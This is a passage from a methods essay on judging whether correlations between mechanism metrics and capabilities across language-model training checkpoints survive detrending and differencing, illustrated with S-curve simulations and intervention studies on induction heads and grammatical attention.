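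Removing a straight line made little difference because these curves are far from straight. The gap had a mean correlation of 0.69 with the epoch, so the line removed only about half of its variance, compared with 95 per cent for the S-curve. The quadratic and logarithmic trends can follow a rise that levels off, and they removed much more of the correlation.

The averages hide large differences between tasks, especially for Qwen3. On a test of grammaticality, Qwen3's correlation fell from 0.69 in levels to 0.30 after removing a linear trend and 0.11 for one-epoch changes. On a test of recognising positive and negative film reviews, removing the trend raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, because the trend had obscured part of the relation.

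### What the fall from 0.84 to 0.44 can mean

Logarithmic detrending may have removed general progress, but it would equally have removed a real link that grew quickly at first and then slowly, so the result doesn't show that about half of the relation was spurious. Li, Fan, Yong and Tran's explanation is about a gradual shift during training, so they may have removed some of the movement they wanted to study.

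Noise could also account for much of the fall. Suppose independent noise makes up 10 per cent of the variance of each metric, and removing the trend takes out 80 per cent of the variance. Noise then makes up half of the remaining variance, and even a perfectly shared signal would give a correlation of only 0.5. When the researchers smoothed both series before taking one-epoch changes, the mean correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.77. Noise would explain that rise, although smoothing also tends to raise correlations between unrelated series that drift.

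The remaining correlation of 0.44 shows that the two metrics had more in common than a logarithmic shape. In a single run with 20 independent checkpoints, a correlation of that size would just miss significance at the 5 per cent level, but it recurred in 79 of 90 runs. A common cause could still explain it. The obvious candidate is how well the model fits its training examples, which affects the gap directly and may also affect the dispersion. This fit may not improve along a smooth curve, so subtracting a time trend may not remove its effect. Controlling for training accuracy would not settle the question either, because training accuracy is part of the gap by definition.

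### The intervention on gradients

Li, Fan, Yong and Tran also ran an intervention, but on an image model rather than the language models. They trained it on artificial examples that combined features shared by a class or a smaller group with features unique to one example. Increasing the unique share from 0.3 to 0.7 widened the final accuracy gap from 18.5 to 52.7 points, which supports their account of where the gap comes from.

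They then changed the gradients during training. For each weight, they kept the sign of every example's gradient but replaced its size with a mixture of that size and the average size over the batch. At full strength, all examples in a batch had gradients of the same size for a given weight. They trained treated and untreated copies from the same saved states for 150 updates.

| Stage at which the intervention began | Median change in the accuracy gap at full strength (points) |
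|---|---|
| Start of training | −0.5 |
| 50% training accuracy | −3.7 |
| 75% | −7.3 |
| 87.5% | −11.8 |
| 93.75% | −4.9 |

The medians cover 12 combinations of batch size and unique share, all from one base seed. In a replication with five seeds at the 75 per cent stage, the gap shrank in every run, by 4.5 points on average. Gradient dispersion was also lower in 51 of the 60 fully treated cases in the main experiment. Evening out the gradients therefore reduced both the dispersion and the gap, at least in this model, which a correlation could not have shown.

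In the replication, the gap between training and validation accuracy shrank mainly because the treated models fitted their training data less well, which weakens the conclusion. Training accuracy fell by 5.4 points and validation accuracy by 1.0. A lower learning rate might have had the same effect. Comparing treated copies with copies slowed down in some other way, at equal training accuracy, would show whether evening out the gradients does anything more specific.

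In the artificial data, the choice of second metric also made a large difference after detrending. In levels, gradient dispersion correlated similarly with the accuracy gap (0.89) and the loss gap (0.83), which is the validation loss minus the training loss. Removing a linear trend changed the correlations to 0.55 with the accuracy gap and −0.15 with the loss gap. The loss gap can grow when a model merely becomes more confident in the answers it already gives, and the dispersion metric excludes most of the effect of confidence by design.

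### A similar ordering in Pythia 1B

In the pretraining run that Ji and colleagues analysed, the median correlation between Fisher trace and ablation effect was also higher for changes (0.51) than for detrended levels (0.15), with the same controls. Differencing is therefore more than a stricter version of detrending, because it gives more weight to fast movements. Two metrics may share these more closely than the slower movements around a trend.

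However, fast movements can be shared by the whole model, and a component's Fisher trace followed the median effect across all components almost as closely as it followed the component's own effect. That comparison favours the median, which is much less noisy than any one component's effect. When Ji and colleagues instead used the effect of another component chosen at random, the correlation was only 0.26. The trace was more strongly correlated with its own component's effect than with a mismatched one in 82 per cent of cases, so part of the relation seems to be specific to the component.

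### The S-curve example under every treatment

In the S-curve example, both the curve and the noise are known. The table collects the expected correlations from the earlier sections.

| Treatment | Version | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | Levels | 0.98 |
| Differences | 1 checkpoint | 0.01 |
| | 5 checkpoints | 0.25 |
| | 10 checkpoints | 0.56 |
| | 20 checkpoints | 0.81 |
| | Between averages of five checkpoints | 0.63 |
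| Time trend removed | Logarithmic | 0.95 |
| | Linear or quadratic | 0.76 |
| | Cubic | 0.21 |
| | Fifth-degree | 0.02 |
| Loss controlled | Exact loss, proportional to the curve | 0 |
| | Exact loss, curved relation | 0.73 |
| | Loss with noise of 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Window | Checkpoints 41–60 | 0.88 |
| | Checkpoints 21–40 or 61–80 | 0.62 |
| | Checkpoints 1–20 or 81–100 | 0.05 |

The two possible explanations so far for these values are that general progress drives both metrics, or that a mechanism slowly builds up a capability. A third is that the two processes are unrelated and have no common driver, but happen to follow S-curves with the same midpoint and steepness. For instance, a model might take as long to learn to match brackets as to spell common names because its training text happens to contain about as many useful examples of each.

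Each metric is again g(t) plus independent noise, so every value in the table stays the same, including those with the loss as a control if the loss follows the same course as before. The same holds for any other treatment, because a treatment is a calculation on the recorded numbers. If those numbers have the same probability distribution under two explanations, so does any result calculated from them. No transformation of a single run can therefore distinguish the three cases, however many checkpoints the researcher saves and however precise the measurements are.

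Unrelated processes can move together without such exact agreement. *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* describes predator-prey simulations in which independent copies of the same system often correlated over time, although they shared no influences and had no fixed starting point.

*Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* likens testing a single pair of series to asking whether diabetes and vision loss are related after seeing one patient. With about 20 or more independent trials, it recommends comparing pairs of series from the same trial (matched pairs) with pairs from different trials (mismatched pairs). In the fine-tuning study, the five runs of one model on one task would give 20 mismatched pairs. If these correlated as strongly as the matched pairs, the course shared by all the runs would be enough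 to explain the matched pairs' correlation. In the equal-timing case, this comparison helps only if the timing varies from run to run.

### Moving one curve in time

When the capability rises 20 checkpoints later than the mechanism, the levels still correlate at 0.90 because both metrics start low and end high. The delay lowers the correlation between the linearly detrended metrics from 0.76 to about 0.12, because the bends in the two curves no longer coincide. The correlation between first differences stays close to zero. In the middle window, the correlation falls only from 0.88 to 0.73 because both metrics are still rising.

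A researcher can detect the delay much better by comparing the curves directly. Fitting an S-curve to each metric would locate its midpoint with a standard error of about 0.6 checkpoints. Even a delay of three checkpoints would be visible, though it would hardly affect the correlation of levels. A delay rules out the simplest version of general progress, in which both metrics follow the same curve at the same time. But it doesn't establish a link, because unrelated processes may also happen in that order. If the capability came first, the mechanism would be less likely to be its source, provided the mechanism metric can detect its early, weak forms.

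*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, could read the information needed for an answer almost perfectly at step 1,000, the first checkpoint tested, but the models' own outputs improved much later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the largest model's outputs rose from 0.52 to 0.91 and passed 0.9 only at the last checkpoint.

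A correlation across these checkpoints would be useless, because the mechanism metric had almost finished rising before the first checkpoint. Xun also pushed the internal activity along the direction that the probe used. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was not clearly greater than that of pushing in random directions. The early information was present, but there was little sign that the models were using it in that form.

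### A guide to common patterns

Two metrics that are strongly correlated in levels but not in first differences may be unrelated series that both drift. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* compared global mean sea level with 10,000 artificial random walks that drifted upward. In levels, more than half of the walks had a correlation with sea level above 0.75. For yearly changes, the average correlation was zero and the highest was 0.37. But the same pattern also appears when noise hides a slow real link, when a link develops at a steady rate, or when one metric follows the other with a delay. The researcher should therefore compare the noise with the change expected between checkpoints. If the noise is larger, the missing correlation is only weak evidence against a link, and the researcher should average neighbouring checkpoints or use a gap that suits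 the hypothesis. If the noise is small, correlating the changes at several lags can show whether there is a delay.

If a correlation remains after removing a linear trend but disappears after removing a cubic one, the metrics probably share one slow bend. General progress, slow co-development, equal timing or two random walks that happen to line up can all produce that bend. Applying the same detrending to simulated random walks shows how likely such a coincidence is. The researcher should then calculate the highest correlation that noise would allow after removing the cubic trend. In the S-curve example this limit is 0.21, so the drop is not evidence against a link. If the limit is high and the correlation is still near zero, the metrics have little in common beyond the bend, and only other runs or an intervention can show what caused the bend. If a result appears after detrending with a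 flexible smoother but almost disappears with a straight line, the researcher should suspect that the smoother produced it, as in the case of Shoeb and colleagues.

A correlation that appears only after controlling for the loss is harder to interpret. Hazratian and colleagues controlled for validation accuracy and saw the correlation for one of their geometric summaries rise from 0.05 to 0.30. General progress may have hidden a real link, for example if it pushes the mechanism metric down and the capability up while the mechanism itself helps the capability. Or the mechanism and the capability may both affect the loss, in which case controlling for the loss creates the correlation.

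The sign of the partial correlation doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because the arithmetic is the same whatever the causes are. If two metrics are uncorrelated with each other, and one correlates with the loss at 0.6 and the other at −0.6, their partial correlation controlling for the loss is 0.56. If both correlate with the loss at −0.6, it is −0.56. A better check is to control instead for the loss on text where the mechanism makes no difference. If the partial correlation persists, the mechanism's effect on the loss can't have created it.

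Finally, a correlation may appear in only one window. The metrics may have varied too little in the other windows, the researcher may have picked the best of many windows, or the relation may hold only during one stage of training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) studies grokking, in which a model performs well on new data only long after it has fitted its training data. A change between stages is expected in this case, and the correlation between curves measured on training data and on test data dropped when grokking began.

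The first step is to compare each metric's spread in every window with its noise. If the spread is similar across windows but the correlation differs, the researcher can set a threshold that allows for the number of windows, starting from a null band like that of Jiménez-González and colleagues. The best test is to look for the same pattern at the same stage of other runs, even if that stage comes at a different step. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, for instance, found phases of expansion and compression in OLMo 2 and Pythia models of several sizes, so those phases are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

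## Checking whether a real relation has been erased

When a correlation vanishes after differencing or detrending, there may never have been a real relation, or the treatment may have erased one. Ventosa-Santaulària's 2009 review *Spurious Regression* calls rejecting a true relation a type I spurious regression and accepting a false one a type II. Most of the literature deals only with false relations, so it gives researchers little help in judging whether the treatment has removed a real one.

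Four checks can help. Simulations need only the noise estimates, and a regression that keeps the levels also needs no new data. Comparing seeds takes extra training runs. Interventions take extra runs or evaluations and a way to manipulate the mechanism.

### Planting a signal of known size

The cheapest check is to run the analysis on artificial series that contain a link and count how often the analysis finds it. Yule and later Granger and Newbold did the reverse, simulating unrelated series to see how often a link appeared. (Yule had no computer and, as *Spurious Regression* recounts, got his random numbers by shuffling playing cards.)

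1. Simulate two unrelated series with the same number and spacing of checkpoints as the real ones. Give each the noise estimated for that metric, including any correlation between neighbouring checkpoints or between the two metrics. If the treatment should remove a shared trend, include such a trend.
2. Run the whole analysis on at least 1,000 such pairs, including any smoothing and any search over lags. Set the threshold so that 5 per cent of the pairs exceed it.
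3. Add the same slow component to both series. Take its shape and duration from the hypothesis, and its size from the smallest link that would matter. If the hypothesis doesn't fix the timing, vary it at random.
4. Run the analysis again. The share of pairs that now exceed the threshold is the detection rate.
5. Repeat this with components of other sizes, and report the size at which the detection rate reaches 80 per cent.

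Real series from two different seeds can replace the simulated pair, which avoids having to model the noise.

The table gives approximate detection rates for the S-curve example, with g(t) as the planted component and no other trend.

| Treatment | Expected correlation | Threshold | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear trend removed | 0.76 | 0.20 | nearly 100% |
| Changes between averages of five checkpoints | 0.63 | 0.55 | 75% |
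| Cubic trend removed | 0.21 | 0.20 | 55% |
| Fifth-degree trend removed | 0.02 | 0.20 | 5% |
| First differences | 0.01 | 0.24 | 5% |

First differences and the fifth-degree fit detect the planted curve about as often as they would report a link in pure noise. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, the shared rise would have to be about a fifth larger with the cubic fit and nearly six times as large with first differences.

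How much a null result says depends on the detection rate D and the false positive rate F. A null result multiplies the odds of a link by

(1 − D) / (1 − F)

If a researcher initially gives a link of the planted size a 50 per cent chance of existing, and the false-positive rate F is 5 per cent, the effect of a null result depends on the detection rate D. The probability of a link stays at 50 per cent if D is 5 per cent. It falls to 32 per cent if D is 55 per cent, 17 per cent if D is 80 per cent and 5 per cent if D is 95 per cent. A detection rate of 80 per cent is a reasonable minimum for calling a null result informative. At 95 per cent, a null result is as strong evidence against the link as a positive result from the same test is for it.

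A detection rate applies only to the shape the researcher planted. An analysis that detects an S-curve 75 per cent of the time may still miss a steady rise, because differencing removes it entirely. A high detection rate also does not make a positive result trustworthy, because the analysis would detect general training progress of the same shape just as often.

### Keeping the levels in the model

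Two random walks usually drift apart, but they are cointegrated if some combination of them, such as C − βM, keeps returning to a fixed level. Here C is the capability metric, M is the mechanism metric and β is the long-run change in C per unit change in M. Cointegration is the main exception to the rule against correlating random walks. *Spurious Regression* notes that an ordinary regression in levels works particularly well on cointegrated series, because its estimates approach the true values faster than usual.

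An error-correction model, a form first proposed by the econometrician Denis Sargan, describes how two such series stay together:

ΔC(t) = α(C(t − 1) − βM(t − 1)) + γΔM(t) + error

The term in brackets is the gap between the capability and the level that the mechanism supports, measured at the previous checkpoint. If the usual gap isn't zero, the model also needs a constant. If the capability adjusts to the mechanism, α is negative. With α = −0.2, a fifth of the gap closes at each checkpoint. The coefficient γ is the immediate response to a change in the mechanism.

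An analysis of differences alone fits

ΔC(t) = γΔM(t) + error

and so drops the α term, which contains all the information about levels. Suppose that M is a random walk, β is 1, γ is 0 and α is −0.1. After a lasting increase in the mechanism, the capability makes up half the difference in about seven checkpoints and eventually all of it. The first differences nevertheless have an expected correlation of zero, for the same reason as with a delay of one checkpoint.

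The standard test for cointegration regresses C on M and checks whether the residuals wander. To check this, it regresses each change in the residual on the residual's previous value. With 100 checkpoints, the t statistic must be below about −3.4 to indicate cointegration. The threshold is strict because β has already been fitted to make the residuals as small as possible.

This test works poorly on training curves because they are short and level off. If a tenth of the gap closes at each checkpoint, a run of 100 checkpoints typically gives a t statistic between −2 and −3, so the test would miss most such links. Checkpoints after both metrics have levelled off add little, because the mechanism is no longer changing, so they can't show whether the capability follows it.

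The test also assumes that the shared movement is a random walk, but many metrics follow a single smooth rise. In the S-curve example, C − M contains only noise, and the t statistic would be about −10. The test would find cointegration in almost every run, whatever produced g(t).

Measurement noise can look like error correction. If the capability scores too high at one checkpoint by chance, the gap is too large and the next score tends to be lower. Fitting the model to the S-curve example with β = 1 would give an α of about −0.67 and a γ of about 0.35. A researcher might conclude that the capability closes two-thirds of the gap at every checkpoint, although neither metric responds to the other. Taking the bracket from two checkpoints earlier can guard against this. If the noise is independent, it no longer contributes to α, while a true α of −0.1 shrinks only to about −0.09.

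The two metrics may also level off at different times. If the capability follows the same S-curve as the other metric but 20 checkpoints later, the gap between them widens to 0.46 and then closes, so there is only one episode from which to estimate α. The review cites Peter Phillips, who called both random walks and fixed trends "heroically naive" models of economic series, and neither model fits a curve with a ceiling any better. Error-correction models are most useful for long series that keep wandering, and even then a planted-signal test should show that the fitted α can distinguish a real adjustment from noise.

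### Comparing runs with different seeds

The researcher can subtract the average across seeds at each training step, then check whether runs that are ahead on the mechanism are also ahead on the capability. Unlike first-differencing, this keeps slowly changing differences between runs.

The comparison works only if the runs differ. Suppose both metrics follow the S-curve in every run, but its midpoint varies between runs. Halfway through training, the deviations of the two metrics correlate at about 0.85 if the midpoint's standard deviation is five checkpoints, and at 0.20 if it is one checkpoint. If all the runs develop alike, the correlation is zero, however much the capability depends on the mechanism.

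Each run counts as roughly one observation, because a run that is ahead at one checkpoint is usually ahead at the next. With ten runs, the number PolyPythias provides at each model size, a correlation must exceed 0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80 per cent probability takes about 29 runs, and detecting one of 0.3 takes about 85. Runs that learn faster will also be ahead on both metrics. Comparing runs at equal loss avoids this but risks overcontrol.

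Few studies have enough runs for this. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 small language models that differed only in their seeds. The training data stated relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the cities' coordinates, so each model had to form its own internal map. Yang and Park then fine-tuned every model on a new task, calculating the angle between two lines that connect pairs of cities. The fine-tuning examples never combined cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, but the test questions did.

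The final pretraining losses all lay within a 5 per cent band, but accuracy on the test questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Loss and accuracy had a correlation of −0.41, yet only 2 of the 27 runs with the lowest loss were among the 15 that generalised best. The score of a linear probe that predicted the answer from each model's internal activity before fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.32 with later accuracy. That is clearly significant with 278 runs, but with ten runs a true correlation of that size would reach significance only about one time in seven.

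Yang and Park also compared 266 of the models at equal loss by fine-tuning each from the checkpoint where its held-out loss first reached about 0.96. Accuracy after fine-tuning still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45, and it had a correlation of 0.84 with the accuracy reached by fine-tuning the same model from its final checkpoint. How far the loss had fallen therefore explains little of the difference in accuracy between runs.

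An intervention revealed a much stronger link than the probe did. Yang and Park trained two poor models to reproduce the internal activity of one of the best, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy at about 0.07. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates raised accuracy from 0.17 to 0.90, while supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. The probe's correlation was probably only 0.32 because the probe measures only part of what makes a map useful. Yang and Park found no single measure of the pretrained models that reliably identified the good ones.

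A correlation across seeds can also miss a link completely. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied attention heads in BERT, a model that predicts masked words. Some heads specialise in grammatical relations, for example by attending from a verb to its object. The mechanism metric was the share of words whose grammatical parent could be identified from these heads' attention. Across 25 finished models with different seeds, this metric showed no relation to accuracy on BLiMP, the grammar benchmark. Twenty-five runs could easily miss a correlation of 0.3, but the scatter plot showed no sign of one. On this evidence alone, the specialised heads would seem irrelevant to the model's grammatical ability.

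### Suppressing grammatical attention during training

Chen and colleagues then changed the training loss. They trained three models with a penalty that grew with the attention between grammatically related words, three with a reward in place of the penalty, and three with neither. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 |
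| Grammatical attention suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Grammatical attention rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |

In ordinary training, grammatical attention rose abruptly and grammar scores jumped soon afterwards. When the mechanism was suppressed, neither jump occurred. This is good evidence that the mechanism, or something closely tied to it, helps BERT learn grammar. The suppressed models still scored well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the result does not show that grammar is impossible without the mechanism. The penalty used to suppress it also raised the loss, so part of the damage may have been general. A penalty of similar strength on unrelated pairs of words would have tested that.

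Rewarding grammatical attention did not improve grammar, so the mechanism may only need to reach a certain strength. If all 25 models had passed that point, the remaining differences between them would not matter, which could explain why the comparison across seeds found nothing. In *Misleading Endpoints*, a talk on training dynamics, Angelica Chen makes the related point that a feature can be unrelated to performance at the end of training and still have caused important learning near the beginning.

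### Suppressing and strengthening induction heads

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) applied the same approach to induction heads in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*. They penalised the heads' characteristic attention pattern in two-layer models. Prefix matching fell almost to zero, and the in-context learning score fell with it, which supports the link that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

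Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how far this link extends in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model in the usual way and another without any reward for predicting tokens that an induction head could copy from earlier in the text. Such tokens made up 31.7 per cent of the training data. They tested both models on 34 tasks that require inferring a rule from examples and producing a new answer, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries with their capitals.

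| Measure | Ordinary training | No reward for copying |
|---|---|---|
| Heads with a prefix matching score above 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Accuracy on the 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the answer absent from the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The model lost most of its ability to copy but could still infer rules, and that ability appeared at about the same time in both models. To check whether copying declined simply because the model had fewer tokens to learn from, Şahin and colleagues removed the reward from the same number of randomly chosen tokens. That model still repeated random tokens with 93.5 per cent accuracy at step 5,000.

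In the intervention experiment, the in-context learning score jumped in the ordinary model and got worse in the modified one. When Şahin and colleagues computed the score only on tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models scored about the same. The joint rise that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore reflects a real link between induction heads and copying, but it is poor evidence that the heads enable other kinds of in-context learning. No treatment of the original two series could have separated copying from these other kinds, because the score combined them.

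Controlling for the loss would also have been misleading here. At step 5,000, the validation loss was 2.67 in the ordinary model and 3.76 in the model without a reward for copying, although the two inferred rules similarly well. The main comparison used one seed per condition, but two further seeds and a larger model showed similar trends. Accuracy was low on many tasks, so the result may not hold for more capable models.

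Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction heads instead. They inserted short sequences of random tokens, each followed by a copy of itself, into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. At the two smaller sizes, the models trained on this text had slightly more induction heads, and the heads appeared in earlier layers. Performance on standard benchmarks hardly changed, and the 1-billion-parameter model trained without these insertions did best on simple tasks learned from examples.

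They also disabled the strongest 2 per cent of induction heads in each layer. In the smallest models, this reduced the score on the simple tasks by 22.6 per cent after ordinary training but by only 4.9 per cent after training with the extra copies. At 1 billion parameters, the reductions were 19.5 and 14.5 per cent. The added heads seem to have been largely redundant. A mechanism metric can therefore rise without the model depending more on the mechanism. This would weaken the metric's correlation with the capability even where a causal link exists. The inserted sequences also displaced some natural text, which may have cancelled a small benefit.

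Another option is to change when a mechanism forms, which suits slow co-development because it doesn't require removing the mechanism. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculated which training tokens most affect the formation of the induction circuit in a model with 3 million parameters. By giving those tokens more or less weight, they made the circuit form earlier or later, or prevented it from forming. If a capability shifts by the same amount as the mechanism in such an experiment, coincidence is no longer a plausible explanation for their shared timing. General progress could still explain it, unless the model's other abilities develop at the same time as before.

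In very small models, researchers can test the alternatives one by one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a model whose development on a simple task can be summarised by 19 numbers. Only three of them grew large, and together they formed an induction head. The emergence of this head drove the fall in the loss, and the head still emerged, slightly sooner, when the researchers held the other numbers at zero.

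### Intervening at each checkpoint

Disabling a mechanism at a saved checkpoint takes less compute than retraining, but it shows only whether the model uses the mechanism at that stage. Suppressing the mechanism during training can show whether the model needs it in order to learn. Chen and colleagues warn that removing a component may also damage a finished model simply because other parts have adapted to the component's presence.

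Disabling attention heads at individual checkpoints and suppressing them from the start of training can give different results. Aoyama and Wilcox studied why language models become worse at predicting human reading times once specialised heads have formed. When they disabled one head at a time at several checkpoints, no relation between a head's specialisation and the effect of disabling it survived correction for multiple tests. Suppressing the heads from the start of training reduced the deterioration in many cases, though less consistently for induction heads than for grammatical attention.

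Xun measured a mechanism's causal effect at eight checkpoints in each of six Pythia models. In 43 of the 48 cases, a push along the linear probe's direction did not clearly change the model's preference for the right answer more than random pushes did. Stronger pushes had no clearer effect in these cases. Of the other five effects, four were negative, all at step 1,000 or 2,000, and one was positive, in the largest model at step 8,000. About two of 48 cases would fall outside the range of random pushes by chance, so these five are weak evidence of an effect. The models' activity along the probe direction grew by a factor of 2 to 57 during training, so the information became more prominent, but the direction gained no detectable influence on the answer.

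This null result needs the same scrutiny as a correlation that disappears after detrending. The largest effect of a standard push in the study was 0.016, while Xun puts the noise floor at about 0.03 for the two largest models, so a real effect of 0.02 in those models would have gone unnoticed. The push also stayed the same size while the models' own activity grew. In the largest model, the push was about 26 times the typical activity along that direction at step 1,000, but less than half of it at the end. The models may also use the same information in another direction or at several layers at once.

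The researcher could also test the method with a planted signal, by pushing each checkpoint along a direction known to affect the answer, such as one computed from the output weights of the two answer tokens. They could then reduce the push until its effect was as small as the smallest effect of interest. If the method still detected the effect at least 80 per cent of the time, a null result for the probe direction would be informative.
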